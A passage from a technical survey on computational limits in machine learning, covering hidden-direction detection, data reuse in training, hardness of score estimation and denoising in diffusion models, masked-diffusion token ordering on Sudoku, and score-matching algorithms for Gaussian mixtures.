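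*Learning from higher-order correlations, efficiently* (Székely, Bardone and colleagues, 2023) studies the same kind of data under the name "spiked cumulant model". Cumulants are combinations of moments, and for a Gaussian all cumulants above the second order are zero. In this model, the fourth-order cumulant is the first that reveals v. The paper derives an exact formula for the average of the squared likelihood ratio under the null distribution. This average stays bounded when n grows more slowly than d, so strong detection is impossible in that regime. In small dimensions, an exhaustive search began to succeed at about d samples. The paper's low-degree threshold is again about d².

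To test neural networks, they turned detection into a classification task. Half the samples were pure noise, half came from the spiked model, and labels showed which was which. They compared two methods:

- a two-layer network with 5d hidden units, all of whose weights change during training;
- random features, a similar network whose first layer stays at its random initial values.

The fully trained network learned the task from a number of samples proportional to d², while random features did no better than guessing. With about d² samples, fixed features can fit only quadratic functions of the input, but separating the two classes takes a degree-four polynomial. In an easier version, where the classes differed in variance along v, the trained network needed about d samples and random features about d².

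The d³-sample requirement for plain stochastic gradient descent applies to a single unit trained without labels in one pass through the data, so the network's success with d² samples does not contradict it. Experiments in moderate dimensions also cannot determine an exponent exactly.

### When two hidden signals are related

Real data usually contain many structures, and an easy one can help an algorithm find a hard one. *Sliding Down the Stairs* (Bardone and Goldt, 2024) adds a second special direction u, along which the data are Gaussian but have higher variance. A hidden number λ sets each sample's position along u, and ν sets its position along v as before.

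If λ and ν are independent, u is easy to find, but finding v still takes about d³ samples. If they are positively correlated, as when ν is the sign of λ, the loss gains a term proportional to (w·u)(w·v). This makes the slope towards v proportional to w·u instead of (w·v)³, so the network finds both directions after about d log² d samples. For a single unit, the proof requires w·u and w·v to start with the same sign, as they do in half of all runs. A wide network nearly always contains some units that do.

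In simulations with 128 dimensions and 512 hidden units, the network began to use the non-Gaussian part of the data after about 10,000 steps when the variables were correlated, compared with more than a million when they were independent. However, the correlation also makes v detectable in the covariance matrix, so ordinary PCA would find it too. These data therefore have no statistical-computational gap for the training method to overcome.

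In *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA*, Conde Mendes, Bardone and colleagues (2026) removed all trace of v from the covariance matrix by making λ and ν uncorrelated but still dependent. For example, ν could be 1 when |λ| exceeds 0.67 and −1 otherwise. The average of λ²ν is then not zero, which adds a term proportional to (w·u)²(w·v) to the loss. Once training has found u, this term steadily pulls w towards v.

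An autoencoder is a network that compresses each sample and then tries to reconstruct it. With a single nonlinear hidden unit, it can recover part of v without labels from a number of samples proportional to d. The right nonlinearity depends on the link. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, usually works when the link is through λ²ν. The S-shaped function tanh fails in this case because its symmetry removes the third-order term from the loss. When the first link is through λ³ν, tanh works and ReLU fails.

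### Reusing the same samples

The single-index model is a supervised problem in which each input x is d-dimensional Gaussian noise and its label y is a function of the projection v·x. Misiakiewicz (2025), in *A Short Tutorial on the Computational Complexity of Deep Learning*, explains that on the order of d samples determine v, but polynomial-time methods can need a higher power of d.

If the labels are y = g³ − 3g with g = v·x, then in one pass of training with the squared loss, the useful part of the gradient is an average of y times some function of x. The averages of y·g and y·(g² − 1) are both 0, so the signal first appears at order three and training needs about d² samples. But the average of y³·g is 324, so an algorithm that could cube the labels would find a signal at order one and need only about d samples.

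Using a batch twice has a similar effect. The first step on a sample moves the weights in the direction of x by an amount proportional to y. When the sample is used again, the hidden unit's input has shifted in proportion to y, and the unit's nonlinearity turns this shift into terms with y², y³ and higher powers in the next gradient. *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (2024) describes how two steps on the same batch of order d samples can be enough to find part of v.

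Reusing data has limits even with labels. If y is an even function of g, no transformation of the label produces a signal at order one, and *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (2024) finds that a fixed number of steps on the same batch does not recover v. *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025) points out the puzzle that the best known guarantees for training on the full data set in very small steps still depend on the original order of the signal. Changing the loss function or the step size can also introduce the higher powers of y.

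Without labels, there is no y to transform. In ICA, the distribution of x matches a Gaussian up to the third moment, so the signal in every query is of at least order four, whatever function the query uses. If the low-degree prediction is right, reusing samples could at best reduce the number needed from d³ to d². Bardone and Goldt list the effect of reuse on such problems as an open question. In a small test with 25 dimensions, Ricci and colleagues found that FastICA behaved the same whether it reused its samples or drew new ones.

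### What carries over to large models

The SQ bounds hold for networks of any size or design, as long as the batches are large relative to the precision. A network with 10¹² weights that trains for a million steps makes 10¹⁸ queries. By the formula given earlier, finding a hidden parity on 100 bits with tolerance 0.001 takes at least 4 × 10²³ queries, even for a randomised algorithm that succeeds only two thirds of the time. A network a hundred times larger would still make too few queries.

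The slow start in ICA is much less certain to carry over to natural data. The theorems cover single-unit networks and data that are Gaussian except in one or two hidden directions. Natural data usually have informative means and covariances, and their different structures depend on one another. When Bardone and Goldt trained a two-layer network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the loss fell smoothly, without the long plateau of the independent model, and the network moved quickly from Gaussian to non-Gaussian features of the images. In earlier experiments that they cite, removing the non-Gaussian features from the training images lowered the accuracy of some networks by up to 65 percentage points.

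The order of learning does seem to carry over. In *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026) trained a network to remove noise from CIFAR-10 images. For about the first 1,000 steps, it did equally well on real images and on Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance, so it was not yet using anything beyond those two statistics. It did better on the real images only later. They found the same order on photographs of faces, and cite similar results for image classifiers and language models that predict the next word.

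These experiments show that networks find the accessible non-Gaussian structure in natural data, but they cannot show how much structure remains hidden because it does not appear in low-order statistics. Maleki and colleagues list the role of computational gaps in systems trained this way as an open problem.

A low loss on new data does not show that a network has found the direction v. In the model of Conde Mendes and colleagues, a linear autoencoder reconstructs new samples more accurately than the nonlinear one but misses v entirely. They propose testing the learned direction on a separate task, using a few labels that depend on v.

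## What generative models can learn and sample

A generative model learns from unlabelled data and then produces similar new examples, such as images or text. A computational obstacle can arise in any of three tasks. Learning a distribution means using samples to build a program that generates new samples or computes the density at any point. Estimating the score means learning the gradient of the log density, which points in the direction where the density rises fastest. Sampling from a known distribution means generating examples from its full description, without learning.

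Diffusion models, the standard method for images, generate samples by way of the score. For an equal mixture of N(−2, 1) and N(2, 1), the score at x is −x + 2 tanh(2x). At x = 1 this is about 0.93, which points towards the nearer centre. In training, a diffusion model mixes each data point x₀ with Gaussian noise z:

x_t = e^(−t) x₀ + √(1 − e^(−2t)) z.

The score of the noisy data at x_t is

(e^(−t) E[x₀ | x_t] − x_t) / (1 − e^(−2t)),

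so learning the score amounts to learning to guess the clean point from the noisy one. To generate a sample, the model starts from pure noise and follows the estimated scores back to t = 0.

### Small networks whose output is hard to learn

Many generative models pass Gaussian noise through a neural network. If the network is a single layer of ReLU units, known algorithms can efficiently learn the distribution of its output. Chen, Li and Li (2022), in *Learning (Very) Simple Generative Models Is Hard*, prove that statistical query (SQ) algorithms cannot, in general, do this efficiently for networks with one hidden layer. In their hard examples, each output coordinate depends on only O(log d/log log d) hidden units, and all weights are polynomial in d. Earlier hardness results required two hidden layers and polynomially many units.

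The proof disguises a hidden-direction problem as a network:

1. Start from the quadrature points that match Gaussian moments. For three points, a step function sends a Gaussian input below −0.97 to −1.73, an input above 0.97 to 1.73, and everything between to 0. Its output matches five moments.
2. Replace each jump with a steep slope, because a ReLU network is continuous. Very steep slopes keep the moments almost unchanged but need enormous weights.
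3. Flatten the slopes gradually. A differential equation adjusts the heights of the steps at the same time, so that the moments stay fixed. Stopping before neighbouring slopes collide leaves weights of at most m^O(m), where m is the number of matched moments.
4. Add a little Gaussian noise through a second input, fill the other d − 1 directions with fresh Gaussian inputs, and rotate the result so that the unusual direction is secret.

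The weights stay polynomial in d only if m is at most of order log d/log log d. The SQ theorem for hidden directions then requires d^Ω(log d/log log d) queries, or an answer of correspondingly high accuracy. This bound grows faster than every polynomial, but its exponent grows slowly. At d = 1,000,000, log d/log log d is only about 5.

The proof rules out learning to within total variation distance 1/4, so even a rough approximation is hard. This holds whether the algorithm has to describe the network or may output any distribution that is close enough. The theorem covers only SQ algorithms and specially chosen weights, so it leaves open whether typical networks of this size are hard to learn.

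### Accurate scores would reveal the hidden direction

In 2023, Chen, Chewi and colleagues proved that accurate scores at every noise level are enough to sample from almost any distribution in polynomial time. The main condition is that the scores do not change too abruptly. The theorem takes the scores as given, so it does not show that generation is easy when they must first be learned.

Song (2024), in *Cryptographic Hardness of Score Estimation*, shows that the difficulty reappears there. The hard distributions are the equally spaced parallel pancakes from continuous LWE. An algorithm that estimated their scores accurately could tell pancakes from pure noise, using the following test:

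1. Run the score estimator on the unknown data.
2. Draw fresh standard Gaussian points z and evaluate the estimated scores s(z) there.
3. Compute the average of ‖s(z) + z‖² at each noise level, and take the largest.

If the data are Gaussian, the true score is −z and the result is close to zero. The result cannot also be close to zero for pancakes. If it were, the same score estimates would be accurate for both distributions, and following them back from noise would have to produce both Gaussian data and pancakes, which is impossible because the two distributions are far apart.

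The test works when the average squared error of the score estimates is below a small constant divided by log d. At d = 1,000,000, ignoring constants, this is an error of length about 0.27, compared with a typical score length of 1,000. Under the lattice assumptions described earlier, no polynomial-time algorithm can be that accurate on every pancake distribution.

In the hard cases, an exhaustive search over directions needs only polynomially many samples, and standard residual networks can approximate the score efficiently once the direction is known. This hardness is therefore not explained by a shortage of data or the choice of network. By the theorem of Chen, Chewi and colleagues, the whole difficulty of learning lies in score estimation.

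*DDPM Score Matching and Distribution Learning* reaches a similar conclusion through density estimation. It uses an identity that expresses the log density at a point in terms of the denoising loss there, integrated over all noise levels. Accurate score estimates therefore give accurate density estimates at most points, so the hardness of density estimation for general Gaussian mixtures implies that estimating their scores is also hard.

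Generating convincing samples can be much easier than estimating the score. Song points out that plain Gaussian noise would pass every polynomial-time test for Gaussian pancakes, provided the test is not given the hidden direction. A polynomial-time algorithm could not find that direction even with unlimited access to genuine pancake samples. A diffusion model with accurate scores would contain information that nobody could efficiently extract from its output.

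### A distribution that is easy to sample, but not by diffusion

For pancakes, the score is easy to compute once the direction is known, but in other problems the ideal denoiser is hard to compute even when the distribution is known exactly. In *Computational bottlenecks for denoising diffusions*, Montanari and Vu (2025) study a p × p matrix x = uuᵀ, where u is a random unit vector with s non-zero entries, each ±1/√s. It is easy to sample x directly by choosing the positions and signs of the non-zero entries at random and then computing uuᵀ.

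A diffusion model instead has to recover x from

y_t = t·x + √t·g,

where g is Gaussian noise. Here t measures the strength of the signal and increases during generation. When s is much larger than √p and much smaller than p, the optimal denoiser starts to work at t ≈ 2s log(p/s). Fast denoisers are conjectured to do no better than guessing the average, which is nearly zero, until t reaches p/2. For p = 10,000 and s = 300, the thresholds are about 2,100 and 5,000.

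During training, every noisy matrix contains a real signal, so a good denoiser recovers it once t exceeds p/2. Generation starts with no signal, so the denoiser has to create one. Below t = p/2, the best fast denoiser returns a matrix close to zero, so the process remains close to pure noise. Above p/2, a denoiser that detects pure noise still returns zero because there is no signal to recover. The model therefore generates matrices close to zero even though its training loss is nearly optimal.

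Montanari and Vu prove that some polynomial-time denoisers fail in this way, although the gap between their loss and that of the best polynomial-time denoiser can be smaller than any fixed power of 1/p. They also prove that, for a slightly modified distribution, every near-optimal polynomial-time denoiser fails if its output does not change too sharply with its input. Denoisers that vary more sharply might still succeed, but minimising the loss would be a poor way to find them, because denoisers that fail have almost as low a loss.

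The result depends on the training objective as well as the diffusion process. A contrived denoiser can use the first random numbers to choose one valid matrix, then return that matrix at every step. It generates perfect samples, but its average squared error is about 2, whereas always returning zero gives an error of 1. A practical fix for this example is to run the diffusion on u and multiply afterwards, though finding such a shortcut from data can be hard.

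In an experiment with p = 350 and s = 20, half of the true matrices were zero and half had the form uuᵀ. A trained graph neural network denoised better than two versions of a spectral method, but none of the three got past the barrier at t = 175. The matrices generated with the network had norms close to 0, although half should have had norm 1. The Wasserstein distance between the generated and true distributions (the smallest average distance samples must be moved to turn one into the other) was at least 0.48, close to the predicted 0.50. The formula above gives an optimal threshold of about 115, so the failure fits the theory, though s is barely larger than √p ≈ 19.

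Random linear codes are another example. Multiplying random bits by a known matrix modulo 2 produces a codeword immediately, but denoising a codeword means decoding a random code.

Some distributions may be impossible to sample with any practical algorithm, even when they are fully known. In the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, many two-valued variables interact in pairs with random strengths, and a parameter β scales these interactions. The survey *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that a diffusion-type algorithm provably samples well for β < 1/2, while no stable algorithm can succeed for β > 1. An algorithm is stable if small changes in the interactions change its output only slightly. The survey also describes related models where diffusion-type samplers succeed and standard random-walk methods fail.

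### Filling in tokens in a bad order

Text consists of discrete tokens (words or parts of words), so some diffusion models hide tokens instead of adding Gaussian noise. A masked diffusion model learns to predict any hidden token from any set of visible ones. For a sequence of 10 tokens, it has to learn 5,120 prediction problems, while an autoregressive model, which predicts each token from the earlier ones, has to learn 10.

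*Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best* (Kim, Shah et al., 2025) shows that some of the extra problems are intractable even for simple data. For example, a sequence might first list the colours of many items, each chosen at random from five, and then state for pairs of items whether their colours differ. Every prediction is easy from left to right, because the colours are random and each later token follows from two earlier ones. If the mask hides all the colours and most of the later tokens, the model has to work out the colours from a few pairs known to differ.

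This is a planted colouring problem. When each item appears in about 13.2 to 16 such pairs on average, calculations from statistical physics predict that the visible tokens carry useful information about the colours but no polynomial-time algorithm can extract it. The hardness result assumes these predictions are correct. Random masking produces such cases with constant probability at suitable masking rates.

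Kim and colleagues found a milder version of the same imbalance in real text. They trained transformers on the SlimPajama dataset, each predicting the text in its own fixed order. Random orders gave worse predictions than left-to-right order for the same amount of compute, and orders closer to left-to-right reduced the difference. A masked model trained on all orders had a validation loss of 3.171 when evaluated from left to right and 3.245 in random order.

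Their remedy leaves training unchanged and chooses the order in which positions are filled during generation. One rule fills in the position where the model's top choice has the highest probability. The other fills in the position with the largest margin between the probabilities of the top two choices. Suppose one Sudoku cell has probabilities 0.48 and 0.47 for two digits, while another has 0.45 for one digit and about 0.07 for each of the rest. The highest-probability rule picks the first cell, even though its top two digits are almost equally likely, and the margin rule picks the second.

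They tested both rules on Sudoku and on Zebra puzzles, in which a solver uses a list of clues to match people to houses and other attributes. The training Sudokus could be solved with seven fixed strategies and no backtracking. The harder test set contained puzzles that needed other strategies, backtracking or both. The masked models had 6 million parameters for Sudoku and 19 million for Zebra puzzles, while the autoregressive models had 42 million.

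| Model and order | Sudoku solved | Harder Sudoku solved | Zebra solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked, random order | 6.9% | 3.6% | 76.9% |
| Masked, highest probability first | 18.5% | 9.4% | 98.5% |
| Masked, largest margin first | 89.5% | 49.9% | 98.3% |
| Autoregressive, no help with order | 9.7% | not reported | 80.3% |
| Autoregressive, trained on good orders | 87.2% | 32.6% | 91.2% |

The same Sudoku model thus solved 13 times as many puzzles when only the order changed. The size of the gain depends on the data, since an earlier study using the highest-probability rule reported solving 100% of puzzles in a dataset that Kim and colleagues consider easier.

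Choosing the order lets a model avoid hard subproblems but does not solve them. If a user supplies the pair comparisons and asks for the colours, every order starts from the same hard problem. For language, two studies from January 2026 give mixed evidence. *Thinking Out of Order* (2026) finds that when the prompt asks for the answer before the reasoning, autoregressive models become much less accurate while masked models keep their accuracy, though this advantage weakens in some cases. *The Flexibility Trap* (2026) compared free order with strict left-to-right order in masked language models on reasoning problems. Free order was competitive with one attempt per problem, but it gained less than left-to-right order from many attempts, and the problems it could solve were largely a subset of those solved from left to right. The large gains on Sudoku do not seem to carry over to reasoning in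 text, where left-to-right order already suits the data.

### Mixtures that score matching can learn

Score matching, which trains a model to estimate scores, has also produced new algorithms for Gaussian mixtures. These algorithms are consistent with the lower bounds because they either work only for restricted classes of mixtures or take more than polynomial time.

Gatmiry, Kelner and Lee (2024), in *Learning Mixtures of Gaussians Using Diffusion Models*, treat components with identity covariance. The centres may form a continuous distribution, as long as they lie in k balls of constant radius and no region of centres has too little weight. The algorithm works from high noise to low:

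1. Treat all the data as one cluster at the highest noise level.
2. Add noise to the samples and fit a polynomial that predicts the clean point, with a separate polynomial for the region around each current cluster centre.
3. Whenever the noise level has halved, use the fitted denoiser to clean the data, and recompute the cluster centres.
4. After the last level, generate new samples by running the reverse process with the fitted scores.

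Both the time and the number of samples are quasi-polynomial. For finite mixtures, the algebraic method of Diakonikolas and Kane has smaller exponents and needs no minimum weight. But the diffusion method also covers continuous mixtures, including data near a curved low-dimensional surface, for which no subexponential algorithm was known. The guarantee is far from practical. At d = 100 and ε = 0.01, the formula for the polynomial degree gives about 44,000, ignoring constants.

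*Learning general Gaussian mixtures with efficient score matching* (Chen, Kontonis and Shah, 2024) gives an algorithm for mixtures of k Gaussians in d dimensions whose covariance matrices may differ. The components may overlap, but the variances must lie between fixed positive bounds, the centres and covariances must lie in a bounded region, and no weight may be smaller than a fixed power of 1/k. Under these conditions, the algorithm uses d^poly(k/ε) samples and a similar amount of time to build a sampler with total variation error ε. Earlier moment methods for this task took time doubly exponential in k. Equally weighted pancakes of moderate thickness meet the conditions, so the exponent must grow with k for any SQ algorithm.

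*DDPM Score Matching and Distribution Learning* proves that, under standard conditions, minimising the denoising loss over all noise levels estimates parameters as accurately as maximum likelihood when the number of samples is large. An older version of score matching, which adds no noise, can be much less accurate when a distribution has several separate peaks.

### Whether gradient descent finds the score

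Both mixture algorithms fit polynomials, whereas real diffusion models use neural networks trained by gradient descent. Theorems about training neural networks this way cover much simpler cases, and training can fail even in those cases.

Suppose the data come from N(0, 1) and the model is an equal mixture of N(0, 1) and N(100, 1). Near 0, where all the data lie, the model's score is almost −x, the correct value. The score-matching loss is therefore almost zero, although half of the model's samples land near 100. High noise levels help because they make the two components overlap, so the misplaced one affects the score where the data are.

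*Convergence Dynamics of Over-Parameterized Score Matching for a Single Gaussian* (2025) analyses this kind of model with any number of components. Gradient descent always converges to the right answer if the noise is large enough. At lower noise, it converges if all the centres start extremely close to zero, but some components can move away forever from other starting points.

*Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Score Matching in Gaussian Mixtures* (Tyurin, 2026) averages the score error in the loss over the model's own samples instead of the data. In the example, the misplaced component then contributes about 5,000 to the loss. With this loss and a single Gaussian as the target, gradient descent converges from every starting point. For a mixture target, the result requires well-separated target centres and model centres that start at random positions on a large sphere. Each model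 centre then moves close to its nearest target centre with high probability.

The new loss is harder to use in practice because it requires the target's true score at points the model generates, which a data set does not provide directly. The analysis also assumes exact averages, so it leaves out sampling error.

### Why image and text models succeed

The lower bounds apply to the worst distribution in a class, and natural data may be much easier. Researchers have proposed several reasons why, some with much more evidence than others.

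One possible explanation is that the order of text suits the model. In the SlimPajama experiments, changing only the order during training made predictions worse. This is good evidence that order matters, but it does not explain why the left-to-right problems are learnable.

Generative models may also succeed because natural data are hierarchical, as when letters form words and words form sentences. *How Compositional Generalization and Creativity Improve as Diffusion Models are Trained* (2025) notes that under only mild assumptions, the number of samples that diffusion models need grows exponentially with the dimension. A random grammar instead generates data by repeatedly expanding symbols into shorter pieces. For such data, *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) shows that belief propagation, which passes probabilities up and down the tree of expansions, solves the denoising problem. It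 also cites work by Cagnetta and Wyart in which transformers learned to predict the last token of such sequences from a number of samples that grew only polynomially with the sequence length. These tests used synthetic grammars, so they show that hierarchy can make learning feasible, but not that it explains the success on real text and images.

Generative models may also succeed in practice without learning the distribution. The theorems use total variation distance to measure error, while people judge models by inspecting samples and running fast tests. If photographs contained a pancake-like pattern along some secret direction, a model could ignore it and still pass every such test. No fast experiment could confirm or exclude such a pattern, so this explanation is consistent with everything observed but hard to test.

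Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, prove a guarantee for text under a weaker standard of this sort. They show that if a recurrent network minimises the next-token loss, then after any given opening, no algorithm of limited description length that examines the next r tokens can distinguish the network's continuation from real text. The network's size only has to be polynomial in r, however long the documents are. The theorem assumes that optimisation succeeds and leaves open whether gradient descent achieves this.

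### Measuring what a limited learner can extract

Classical information theory ignores running time, so it counts a hidden direction as information even if no fast algorithm can find it. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi et al., 2026) proposes dividing the information in data into two parts, based on the learner's computing budget. Time-bounded entropy is whatever looks random to a learner with that budget, and epiplexity is the structure the learner can extract and build into a reusable program.

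In parallel pancakes data, a learner with unlimited compute would count the hidden direction as structure. If the lattice assumptions hold, a polynomial-time learner could not distinguish the same data from Gaussian noise, so the data would have different epiplexity for the two learners.

*Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the idea to markets, summarises the puzzles that motivated it. Synthetic data can teach a model something useful, even though a deterministic computation adds no classical information. The order of the data also strongly affects what a model learns, as in the masking experiments, even though classical information is the same in every order. A simulator illustrates the role of the budget, because a model can learn a great deal from the simulator's output, but much less if it already has the code.

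Finzi and colleagues suggest using the measure to choose training data, because data with more reusable structure may produce models that transfer better to new tasks, even when the training loss does not improve. The measure cannot detect a statistical-computational gap by itself, because the limited learner cannot distinguish data with a computationally hidden pattern from truly random data.
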